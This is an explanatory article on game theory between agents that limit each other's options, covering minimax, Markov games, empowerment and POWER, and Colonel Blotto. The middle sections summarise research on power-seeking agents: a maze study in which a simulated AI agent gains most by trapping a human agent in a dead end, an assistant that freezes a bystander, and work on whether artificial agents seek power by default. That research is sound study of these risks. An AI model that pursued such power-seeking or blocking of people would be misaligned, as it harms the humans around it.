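# Equilibria between learning agents that limit each other's options

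## What does it mean for one agent to limit another's options?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this field, an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a payoff, such as a person, a firm, an army or a computer program. Part of game theory concerns agents that share an environment and limit each other's options there, as when a guard locks a gate or one fishing fleet empties a ground that another was counting on. Game theorists ask which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side has reason to move away from them. Researchers in multi-agent learning also ask whether agents that start out ignorant of the payoffs, or of the environment itself, reach those outcomes by playing.

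### A contest over two sites

An attacker chooses between two sites. Site A is worth 3 to it and site B is worth 1. A defender can close one of the two, and has to decide which without seeing where the attacker is going. If the attacker arrives at an open site it gets the site's worth, and the defender loses the same amount. At a closed site it gets nothing. The attacker's payoffs are:

| | Defender closes A | Defender closes B |
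|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes to A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker goes to B | 1 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain equals the other's loss. J. D. Williams used the same contest as an exercise in *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), a primer from the research institute RAND, though he scored it by how much of a total of 4 the defender keeps.

No pair of fixed choices holds up. If the attacker is sure to go to A, the defender closes A. The attacker then does better at B, so the defender closes B, and A looks attractive again. An attacker that sticks to one site can count on nothing at all, while a defender that always closes A can count on losing no more than 1. Somewhere between 0 and 1 there is room for both to improve on these guarantees, and they do it with a mixed strategy, a rule that picks actions at random with chosen probabilities. (A pure strategy is one that picks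 a single action for certain.)

Suppose the attacker goes to A with probability p. If the defender closes A, the attacker scores only on its trips to B and averages 1 − p. If the defender closes B, the attacker averages 3p. A well-informed defender will choose whichever is smaller, so the attacker wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible. Since 1 − p falls and 3p rises as p increases, this happens when they are equal. Setting 1 − p = 3p gives p = 1/4, and the attacker then averages 3/4 whatever the defender does.

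The same reasoning applies to the defender. Suppose it closes A with probability q. A trip to A is then worth 3(1 − q) to the attacker, and a trip to B is worth q. The defender minimizes the larger of these when 3(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 3/4. Both trips are then worth 3/4. The attacker can guarantee itself an average of 3/4 and the defender can hold it to that, so 3/4 is the value of the game. This matches Williams's answer, in which the defender keeps 3¼ out of 4.

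The attacker makes three trips in four to B, the poorer site. It is willing to do this because the defender guards A so heavily that A is open only a quarter of the time, while B is open three quarters of the time, so a trip to either brings in 3/4 on average. The attacker also has to favour B because of how the defender would respond otherwise. If the attacker split its trips evenly, the defender would close A every time, and the attacker would average only 1/2.

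The effect gets stronger as the sites grow more unequal. If A is worth w and B is still worth 1, the attacker goes to A with probability 1/(1 + w), and the value is w/(1 + w). If A is worth 99, the attacker visits it once in a hundred rounds on average, and the value is 0.99. The attacker's average payoff stays below 1 however much A is worth, because the defender responds by guarding A almost all the time. *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (Emadi and Bhattacharya, 2020) finds the same inverse relation between worth and attack probability in games with many sites, among the sites that the attacker and defender compete over.

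In general, each player's probabilities keep the *other* player indifferent. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) gives an example from computer security in which the defender's mixture depends only on quantities that matter to the attacker, and the defender's own costs do not appear in the formula.

### Equilibrium, value and the exploitability gap

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player its highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. The mixtures found above (1/4 on A for the attacker, 3/4 on A for the defender) form the only Nash equilibrium of the two-site game. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that any game with finitely many players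 and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided the players may mix.

For zero-sum games the essential result is older. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem. Write u(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses mixed strategy p and the second uses q. Then in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

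max over p of (min over q of u(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of u(p, q)).

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. With mixed strategies the two sides are equal, and that number is called the value of the game. With only pure strategies they can differ, as in the two-site game, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The restriction to finitely many actions matters because some zero-sum games with infinitely many actions have no value.

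Nash pointed out that, for two-player zero-sum games, von Neumann's theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium, and that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game. In other games, a player's payoff may differ greatly between equilibria, so knowing that the players have reached an equilibrium is not enough to determine their payoffs.

A player using a good mixture also needs to hide very little. According to *The Compleat Strategyst*, its opponent may know its probabilities and its whole past record, as long as the next draw stays hidden. The attacker could announce that it goes to A one time in four and still average 3/4. In a single round at equilibrium, though, it takes 3 with probability 1/16, 1 with probability 9/16, and nothing with probability 6/16. Williams warned that expected payoffs are a sensible guide only for a player that can withstand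 this variation. A player that could not survive a bad run should put different payoffs in the table, and the game might then stop being zero-sum.

The exploitability gap measures how far players are from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Suppose both players in the two-site game toss a fair coin. The attacker averages 1 and could get 1.5 by always going to A, a gain of 1/2. The defender could cut its loss from 1 to 1/2 by always closing A, which is also a gain of 1/2, so the gap is 1.

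The payoff alone would be a poor substitute for this measure. If the attacker plays its equilibrium mixture while the defender tosses a coin, the attacker still averages 3/4, the value of the game. But the pair is not in equilibrium, because the attacker could double its average payoff by always going to A, so the gap is 3/4. An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the best opponent, but that protection may require leaving an opponent's mistakes unexploited.

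### Several rounds, and the states an agent can reach

Now let the contest run for two rounds. If the defender's gate opens again after each round, the second round is a copy of the first, and the attacker can expect 3/4 twice, or 1.5 in total. Suppose instead that the defender has a single gate which, once shut, stays shut. In the second round the attacker can see which site is still open and simply goes there. Adding that second payoff (1 if A is shut, 3 if B is shut) to the first gives a new table of totals:

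| | Defender closes A | Defender closes B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first goes to A | 1 | 6 |
| Attacker first goes to B | 2 | 3 |

Closing A is now better for the defender whatever the attacker does, so the defender always closes A. The attacker's best reply is to go to B both times, and it collects 2. The defender has cut the sites open to the attacker from two to one, but it loses more than it did when the gate could move (2 against 1.5), because the attacker now knows where to go. The number of options an agent has left is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will do.

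The two-round contest is a small Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Such a game moves between states, and each state records everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the example the states are "both sites open", "only A open" and "only B open". In each state the players choose actions at the same time, and their choices together determine the payoffs and the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. A strategy for the whole game, usually called a policy, gives a mixture for every state. Long games commonly discount future payoffs by a factor between 0 and 1, which can also be read as the chance that play continues for another round. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) traces the model to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who also proved that it has an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time.

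*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model into machine learning. It describes the method that produced the second table, which adds the (discounted) value of the next state to each immediate payoff and solves the result as a one-round game. The exploitability gap also applies to Markov games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) calls it the duality gap, and computes it by adding the two players' possible gains from each starting state and taking the largest sum.

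Littman's test game was a simplified version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. A player that tries to step onto its opponent's square stays where it is and loses the ball, so a good defence is to stand where the other player wants to go. In some positions a clever opponent can block any fixed choice by the player with the ball forever, and only a random choice guarantees an opening. Littman trained some players with Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent that settles on fixed choices, and others with a variant based on minimax. All of them won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then fixed each player's strategy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax players won 35.0% and 37.5% of those games, where a perfect player would have broken even, but the Q-learning players won none.

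The same dependence on the opponent makes the phrase "reachable states", meaning the states an agent can still get to, ambiguous. In the example of the gate that reopens after every round, one state is "the attacker is inside A".

One way to define an agent's options is to hold the other agent's current behaviour fixed. If the defender keeps closing A three times in four, an attacker that keeps trying A has about a 94% chance of getting in within ten attempts, so A counts as reachable. But the defender could start closing A every time, which would keep the attacker out for good.

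In the other sense, an outcome is within an agent's reach if the agent can bring it about *whatever the other does*. Neither A nor B is then within the attacker's reach, but "inside one of the two sites" is. An attacker that picks a site by coin toss each round finds it open half the time against any defender, so it eventually gets in with probability one. Any state reachable in this sense is also reachable given the other agent's present behaviour, but the converse often fails. For games on graphs, *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) expresses this stronger sense through the attractor of a target, which is the set of starting points from which a player can force play to reach the target whatever its opponent does.

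Some results rule out permanent limits on a player's options by assumption. Zhang's theorem on learning, for example, requires that the expected time to reach any state from any other is bounded, whichever policies the two players follow. Either player can then delay the other, but neither can make a state permanently unreachable. The defender's one-way gate violates this assumption.

### Three ways to limit another agent

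The simplest way to limit another agent is to block its route. In *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks* (2023), an attacker must follow a path to its target, and any defender on that path may intercept it, even one that is not the target. A well-placed node can protect everything behind it. The restriction usually lasts only while the blocker stays in place.

An agent can also limit another's options by using up a resource they share. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* mentions fisheries as a standard application of Markov games. If two fleets fish the same stock, the size of the stock is the state, and each fleet's catch this season reduces what both can catch next season. Neither fleet has to intend harm, and the game is not zero-sum, because both are worse off if they fish the stock to collapse.

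The remaining way is to lower what the other side gets if negotiations fail. Suppose that a fight over the two sites also costs each side 1/4, wherever they go. Fighting then gives the attacker 1/2 on average and costs the defender 1, so both would prefer a deal in which the defender pays the attacker between 1/2 and 1 to stay at home. If the defender first moves two thirds of A's contents out of reach, both sites are worth 1 and the value of the contest drops to 1/2. The range of acceptable payments then falls to between 1/4 and 3/4, so the attacker can expect a worse deal even though no one has attacked.

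These settings call for different notions of a stable outcome. When each side acts alone, without communicating or collaborating, as Nash (1951) assumed in *Non-Cooperative Games*, the stable outcome is an equilibrium. When the parties can make binding agreements, it is a division of the gains. Neyman and Kohlberg (2015) define one such division for Markov games in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, to reflect both competition and cooperation. When agents learn as they play, the stable outcome is a point at which their strategies stop changing. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of requirements leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

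## Are agents that want to keep their options open bound to be rivals?

The attacker in the two-site game knows its goal. Other agents have reason to gather options before they know what they will use them for, since money or a position near a crossroads helps with many different goals. Testing whether one such agent's gain must be another's loss when they share an environment requires a way to measure options. Two common measures are empowerment and POWER.

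### Empowerment and POWER

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing from the theory of communication. They viewed the agent's actions as signals going into a noisy channel, and the state it later finds itself in as the signal that comes out. The mutual information between the actions A and the later state S is

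I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the action. The capacity of a channel is the most mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, accordingly define an agent's empowerment in a state s as

max over p(a) of I(A; S | s),

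where p(a) is a probability distribution over actions, or over sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance.

In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. An agent in a maze that can get to 16 cells within its planning horizon has an empowerment of 4 bits. An agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has zero empowerment, a condition that Salge and colleagues equate with death. They also stress that the maximizing distribution is used to probe what the agent could do, and that the agent may act differently.

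POWER, in capitals to mark the technical sense, brings in goals. Pick a reward function r at random from some distribution D of possible goals, work out the best the agent could do if that were its goal, and average over the distribution:

POWER = expectation over r from D of (max over a of r(a)).

If an agent can reach k cells, and each cell's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, its POWER is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 0.5 with one cell and 0.8 with four. In a Markov game, the agent's discounted future reward from its current state replaces r(a).

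The two measures can conflict. Suppose the attacker in the two-site game can observe whether it ended up in A, in B or shut out. If the defender always closes A, trying A always gets the attacker shut out and trying B always gets it into B, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which site to close, the attacker is shut out half the time whichever site it tries, and its empowerment drops to half a bit. The attacker therefore has more control over where it ends up against the predictable defender, but its best average payoff is only 1, compared with 1.5 against the defender that tosses a coin.

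### Adding up POWER in a constant-sum game

With several players, what one can achieve depends on what the others do. Multi-agent POWER takes the others' strategies as given, so it rests on the weaker sense of "reachable", in which the other agent's present behaviour stays fixed. Each player i has a private type tᵢ, which determines its goal, and a strategy that specifies what to do for each type. Write σ for the whole set of strategies and fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) for the expected reward of action aᵢ to a player of type tᵢ when the others follow σ. Then

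POWERᵢ(σ) = expectation over tᵢ of (max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ)).

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome, whatever their types. A zero-sum game is the case c = 0. In any constant-sum game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium.

A player's best action is worth at least as much as the average of the actions its strategy picks, so POWERᵢ(σ) is at least the reward player i expects under σ. The players' rewards always add up to c, so their expected rewards do too, and the sum of their POWER is therefore at least c. The sum equals c only if every player's strategy already picks a best action for every type that can occur, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

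The surplus over c is a familiar quantity. A player's POWER minus what it actually expects is what it could gain by a best reply, so the surplus is the exploitability gap. In the two-site game, where each player has a single known goal and c is 0, the sums come out as follows:

| Attacker's strategy | Defender's strategy | Attacker's POWER | Defender's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with probability 1/4 | Closes A with probability 3/4 | 3/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
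| Coin toss | Coin toss | 3/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Always A | Coin toss | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 |

The theorem also covers players with hidden goals. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to value A at 3 and B at 1, or A at 1 and B at 3, and only the attacker knows which. In one equilibrium, the attacker goes to the site it values more and the defender picks a site by tossing a coin. The attacker's POWER is then 3/2 and the defender's is −3/2, which again sum to 0. Keeping the goal private doubles the attacker's POWER and lowers the defender's by the same amount.

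Critics have called the result obvious, because not everyone can win a constant-sum game, so good play by one side leaves the others with less. But a natural first guess, that total POWER always equals the constant, is wrong, as the example of the two coin-tossers shows. The theorem also extends a measure that researchers had already studied for single agents, so they can compare the single-agent and multi-agent cases.

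Another complaint is that total POWER goes up when everyone plays badly. This seems to imply that all the players would be better off if they were all incompetent, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. One proposed fix is to count only each player's share of the total. Defenders of the definition reply that POWER is not payoff, and that rescaling it would hide the fact that badly played games give players many chances to exploit each other. This reply seems right, since each of the two coin-tossers has such a chance even though they cannot both profit from it.

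Total POWER can rise when a player improves, as the last row of the table shows, so the theorem does not show that POWER always becomes scarcer as players improve. When the attacker switches from a coin toss to always choosing A, its average payoff rises from 1 to 3/2, but total POWER also rises, because an attacker that always goes to A is easy to stop. A player's own POWER does not depend on its own strategy. In a two-player game, a player lowers its opponent's POWER by becoming harder to exploit, which is not the same as doing better against its current opponent.

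More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agents' payoffs are opposed. It describes how options trade off between agents that are already rivals, so it leaves open whether agents that merely like having options will be rivals.

### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied agents that have no goal except empowerment. In their model, each agent has a channel from its own actions to its own later state. Because the agents are physically coupled, the others' actions also affect that state, and the agent treats this effect as interference, like a second radio station on the same frequency. For an agent with a single direction of movement, the formula reduces to

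empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference)),

where the signal is the variation that the agent's own actions cause in its later state, and the interference is the variation that the others cause. An agent with a signal of 3 and sensor noise of 1 has 1 bit of empowerment. Interference of 2 reduces this to half a bit.

An agent that can push in several directions has to divide a limited budget of effort among them. The best division follows a rule called water-filling, which favours the directions in which the agent's actions show up clearly above the noise. But each agent's division changes the noise that the others face. Shah and colleagues therefore let the agents recompute their divisions in turn, each treating the others' latest choices as fixed, until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only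 its own division. Under certain sufficient conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

This equilibrium concerns only the probing distributions, which are used to measure empowerment. The agents choose their actual movements in a separate step. Each one picks the control action that leads to the state where its empowerment is highest, assuming all the others' actions are zero. An agent that foresaw the other's next push might well choose differently, so the resulting behaviour is not known to be an equilibrium.

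In the smaller of the two experiments, two pendulums each apply torque at their own hinge, and an elastic tendon joins their tips. Each agent's empowerment reflects how much it can influence its own angle over the next 1.3 seconds. The experimenters varied each pendulum's maximum torque and recorded which ended up within one radian of upright. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were close, both could rise together, and each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent has. Neither pendulum got upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5.

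So the same objective can lead to domination or to something like cooperation, depending on the agents' relative strength. When the right-hand pendulum maximized the left-hand one's empowerment instead of its own, the left one reached upright over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not have raised itself alone. Giving the right-hand pendulum more torque widened that range further.

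The larger experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each with a built-in tendency to align with its neighbours. With alignment alone, the flock converged on a single heading, and average empowerment fell because individuals lost control over their own direction. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed substantially higher. This difference in the average shows that the agents were not in a constant-sum contest, in which gains for some are always offset by losses for others.

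### Unrelated goals in a maze

Two agents might also become rivals because of their positions, even if their goals are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested this in a 31-cell maze with one agent representing a human and another representing a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI was not yet optimizing anything. The experimenters then froze those policies and trained the AI agent against them, also for many random goals. This gave a POWER value for each agent in each joint state (each pair of positions). If the two sets of values are negatively correlated, states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

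The goals were statistically independent, but the correlations were negative in every condition:

| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The results in the first column come from the agents' goals, since agents that can pass through each other do not block anything. Each goal attaches a random reward to every *joint* state, so what the human agent receives depends partly on where the AI agent goes, even though their goals are unrelated. An AI agent at a junction has more ways to steer the pair towards states it likes, and those are no better than random for the human agent. In one pair of states, moving the short-sighted AI from a corridor to a junction lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653.

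Adding physical blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they stand next to each other, because each is in the other's way. They therefore share an interest in staying apart, which makes the correlation less negative. Far-sighted agents can exploit blocking. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to seal it off. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

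These correlations probably overstate how much rivalry to expect between equals, because the human agent learned its policies before the AI was optimizing and could not revise them in response. A little common ground is also enough to remove the conflict. On a three-by-three grid with the same training procedure, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated, and it reached zero once the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

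### Rivalry by design and as a side effect

An agent can also explicitly aim to reduce the other's options. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a computer-game opponent that does this. The opponent looks three steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of its own empowerment (weight 0.5), the player's empowerment (−0.5) and its influence on what the player perceives (0.1). The last term keeps it close enough to the player to interfere. Three steps are too few to capture the long-term effects of an injury, so the game also makes a wounded character's actions more likely to fail, which lowers its empowerment immediately.

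In an arena surrounded by lava, the opponent walked up to the player and blocked its movement. Once the opponent could push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every route back. When it could also heal, it kept the player alive in the lava with too little health to escape. This left the player with little empowerment of its own, while a living player under the opponent's control added to the opponent's empowerment. When the designers lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die. In another arena, without lava, lowering that same weight and doubling the negative weight on the player's empowerment turned a character that shot only at intruders into one that hunted the player down. The study is qualitative and reports no success rates, but in it hostility followed directly from giving the other's empowerment a negative weight in the objective.

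An agent can harm another even without the minus sign in its objective. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained an assistant to help one user in a five-by-five grid with a bystander. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere when reached, and boxes obstructed their paths. The assistant either maximized the user's empowerment or pursued the user's inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander.

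The experimenters generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that moved at random. The share of layouts in which this happened was:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
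| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference for the stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as a disturbance, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which weakens the reason to freeze it. Yang and colleagues also prove a general condition. If the assistant picks actions that help the user and harm the bystander more often than a random assistant would, and the bystander's total loss from them exceeds whatever it gains in other ways, then the bystander ends up with less empowerment.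 This result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it locates the cause in the assistant's policy instead of the layout.

The percentages should be interpreted with care. They are based on "effective" empowerment, which is the mutual information for a given way of choosing actions, not the channel capacity. The estimate varies the bystander's first move and then has everyone move at random for two more steps, so it mainly reflects the positions and obstacles that the assistant has brought about. The comparison with a random assistant also counts some failures to help as harm. In one layout, for example, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was. The result is also not an equilibrium between rivals, because only the assistant learns.

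The experimenters changed the assistant's objective to maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it on 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user collected less.

### When is there something to share?

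All these experiments assume that we can tell which of two positions offers more options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved that this is not always possible. He treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. If one set contains another, the larger set gives more power, and an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer it. But in many cases neither set contains the other, so they can't be ranked this way.

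Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one to probability 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it one with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the positions that ignores the agents' goals can predict both choices. POWER does rank them, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

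This weakens the case for inevitable rivalry, since two agents that value different kinds of option can each take the position they prefer. But practically every goal gives an agent some reason to want absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Even so, Tarsney notes that several agents can have such power at once. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals when they want different things and none will defer, because then one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot prevent it.

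A contest is zero-sum when both agents want the same thing and only one can have it, as when one agent needs to enter a cell and the other needs to keep it empty. Contests over options are usually not zero-sum, because each further option tends to add less than the one before. Suppose two agents compete for eight cells that they can't share. An even split gives each agent four cells, or 2 bits of empowerment. If they fight instead, the winner gets seven cells and leaves the loser with one, so the winner has about 2.8 bits and the loser has none. Evenly matched agents would average 1.4 bits each from fighting, so both do better by splitting the cells. Splitting is also better when measured by POWER with independent random rewards, where it gives each agent 0.8, compared with an average of 0.69 from fighting.

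The advantage of splitting disappears if one side is strong enough. An agent that cares about its average empowerment does better by fighting once its chance of winning exceeds about 71%. For an agent that cares about POWER, the threshold is 80%. The pendulums showed a similar pattern. Both rose when they were nearly equal, and one held the other down when they were not, although their setup did not include a choice between fighting and splitting.

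## How do attackers and defenders spread their forces in equilibrium?

Agents that fight over several places at once must decide how much force to send to each. Émile Borel posed this problem in 1921, and game theorists call it the Colonel Blotto game. Each side has a fixed budget of force and divides it among n battlefields without seeing the other's division. The larger force wins each battlefield, and a side's payoff is the number of battlefields it wins. The two payoffs always add up to n, so subtracting n/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. Unused force earns nothing. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, count presidential campaigns, races to collect a set of related patents and the defence of computer networks among conflicts of this general kind.

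### Why no fixed division is stable

Suppose there are five fields, and the weaker side has a budget of 1 while the stronger side has 2. However the stronger side divides its budget, its two most thinly held fields have at most 0.8 between them, so a weaker side that knows the division can win at least two fields. But if the stronger side knows the weaker side's division, it can send slightly more to every field, using barely more than 1 in total, and win all five. In an equilibrium of fixed divisions, each division would be a best reply to the other, so the weaker side would have to win at least two fields and also win none. This is impossible, so no pair of fixed divisions is an equilibrium.

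The same argument works whenever the stronger side has more than its opponent but less than n times as much. With equal budgets and three or more fields, each side could win all fields except one by abandoning the field where the other is strongest, and both cannot do so at once. Only a side with at least n times its opponent's budget can be sure of winning every field with a fixed division, because it can match the opponent's whole budget on each one (if ties go to the stronger side).

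### Roberson's solution

Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets in 2006, and Kovenock and Roberson restate his result. Write S for the stronger side's budget and W for the weaker side's. For three or more fields of equal worth, and W/S greater than 2/n but no more than 1, the equilibrium has these properties:

- The stronger side's force on each field is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2S/n.
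- The weaker side leaves each field empty with probability 1 − W/S, and otherwise draws its force from the same range.
- The weaker side expects to win a share W/(2S) of the fields.

In the example, W/S is 1/2, which is above the threshold of 2/5. The stronger side sends between 0 and 0.8 to each field. The weaker side leaves each field empty half the time and expects to win a quarter of the prize, or 1.25 fields out of five.

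Neither side can improve on this by changing its strategy. If the weaker side sends x to a field, where x is at most 0.8, it wins that field with probability x/0.8. Over all the fields, it expects to win 1/0.8 = 1.25 however it divides its budget of 1. (Sending more than 0.8 to one field would waste the excess.) If the stronger side sends y to a field, it wins half the time because the field is empty, and a further y/1.6 of the time by outnumbering the force it meets. Over five fields, it expects to win 2.5 + 2/1.6 = 3.75 however it divides its budget of 2, as long as every field gets something.

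These conditions describe each field separately, but a side's forces must add up to its budget every time, not just on average. Much of Roberson's proof shows that suitable joint draws exist. In this example, the stronger side needs only two random numbers. It draws u uniformly between 0 and 0.8 and sends u to the first field and 0.8 − u to the second. It then draws v the same way and sends v to the third field. The fourth gets v + 0.4 if v is below 0.4 and v − 0.4 otherwise, and the fifth gets what the third and fourth leave of 1.2. Each field's force is then uniform between 0 and 0.8, and the total is always 2.

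Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's strategy "guerrilla warfare". The weaker side gives up a random half of the fields so that it can fight on roughly even terms in the rest. The stronger side always sends some force to every field, since even a tiny force captures an empty one.

Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, explain that as the weaker side's relative budget falls, it focuses on smaller and smaller random sets of fields, until at the threshold of 2/n it cannot shrink the set any further. At that ratio, the top of the range, 2S/n, equals the weaker side's entire budget.

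The solution for the next range, where W/S lies between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, appears with the field-by-field probabilities in Roberson and Kvasov (2008), *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*. There the weaker side visits each field with probability 2/n, and the stronger side sometimes sends a force as large as the weaker side's whole army. The weaker side's expected share is 2/n − 2S/(n²W). For five fields and a weaker side with a budget of 1, the two formulas give:

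| Stronger side's budget | Weaker side's expected share | How often the weaker side leaves a given field empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Never |
| 2 | 25% | 50% of the time |
| 3 | 16% | 60% of the time |
| 4 | 8% | 60% of the time |
| 5 or more | 0% | Makes no difference |

The first solution still holds when fields differ in value, provided both sides agree on the values and at least three fields share each value. The rule for winning a field matters much more. Lawrence Friedman showed in 1958 that if a side's chance of winning a field equals its share of the total force there, then in equilibrium both sides divide their forces in fixed proportion to the fields' values. Sides therefore randomize because of the rule that a slightly larger force is certain to win. The weaker side does better when luck can overturn a small advantage. With forces of 1 and 2, for example, it wins on average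 a third of the total value instead of a quarter.

If forces come in whole units, each side has finitely many divisions to choose from, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) adds that the equilibria are interchangeable, so any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Computing an equilibrium is hard because there are so many divisions, about four trillion for 100 soldiers on ten fields. In *Sampling Equilibria*, Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found a way to compute approximate equilibria quickly without listing every division. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information*, treat players who learn only from their own payoffs.

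### When the fields are worth different amounts to each side

The game is not zero-sum when the sides value the fields differently. For instance, two armies may both want a port, while only one has any use for the mine beside it. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) found that such games can have several equilibria with different payoffs across whole ranges of budgets and values.

Each side weighs a field's value against the marginal value of its force, which is what one more unit could gain elsewhere. The side that values a field more highly, relative to its own marginal value, behaves there like the stronger side, and the other sometimes leaves the field empty. The ratio of the two marginal values therefore determines which side presses hard on each field. Sometimes more than one ratio fits both sides' budgets, and each gives a different equilibrium.

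Even when both sides agree on what the fields are worth, the game is not zero-sum if unspent force keeps its value. Roberson and Kvasov also analysed this case. In the five-field example, if each field is worth 1 and each unit of force is worth 1 to the side that keeps it, the weaker side still spends everything. The stronger side spends only about 1.58 of its 2 units, because any further force would be worth more kept than spent. The weaker side's expected share of the fields rises from 25% to about 32%.

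### Battlefields that contain games of their own

The classical Blotto game ends once both sides have sent their forces to the fields. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý et al., 2025) adds a second level, in which the two sides play a separate zero-sum game on each field, with payoffs that depend on how many soldiers each has sent there. A political party, for example, first divides its money among states and then decides how to spend it within each one. If soldiers come in whole units and the total payoff is the sum over the fields, an equilibrium always exists and a computer can find one in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

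These problems get large in practice. Afiouni and colleagues compared a standard linear-programming solver with a method in which two learning algorithms play each other repeatedly. On their largest test, the solver had not finished after about seven hours, while the learning method brought the exploitability gap below 0.002 in under three hours.

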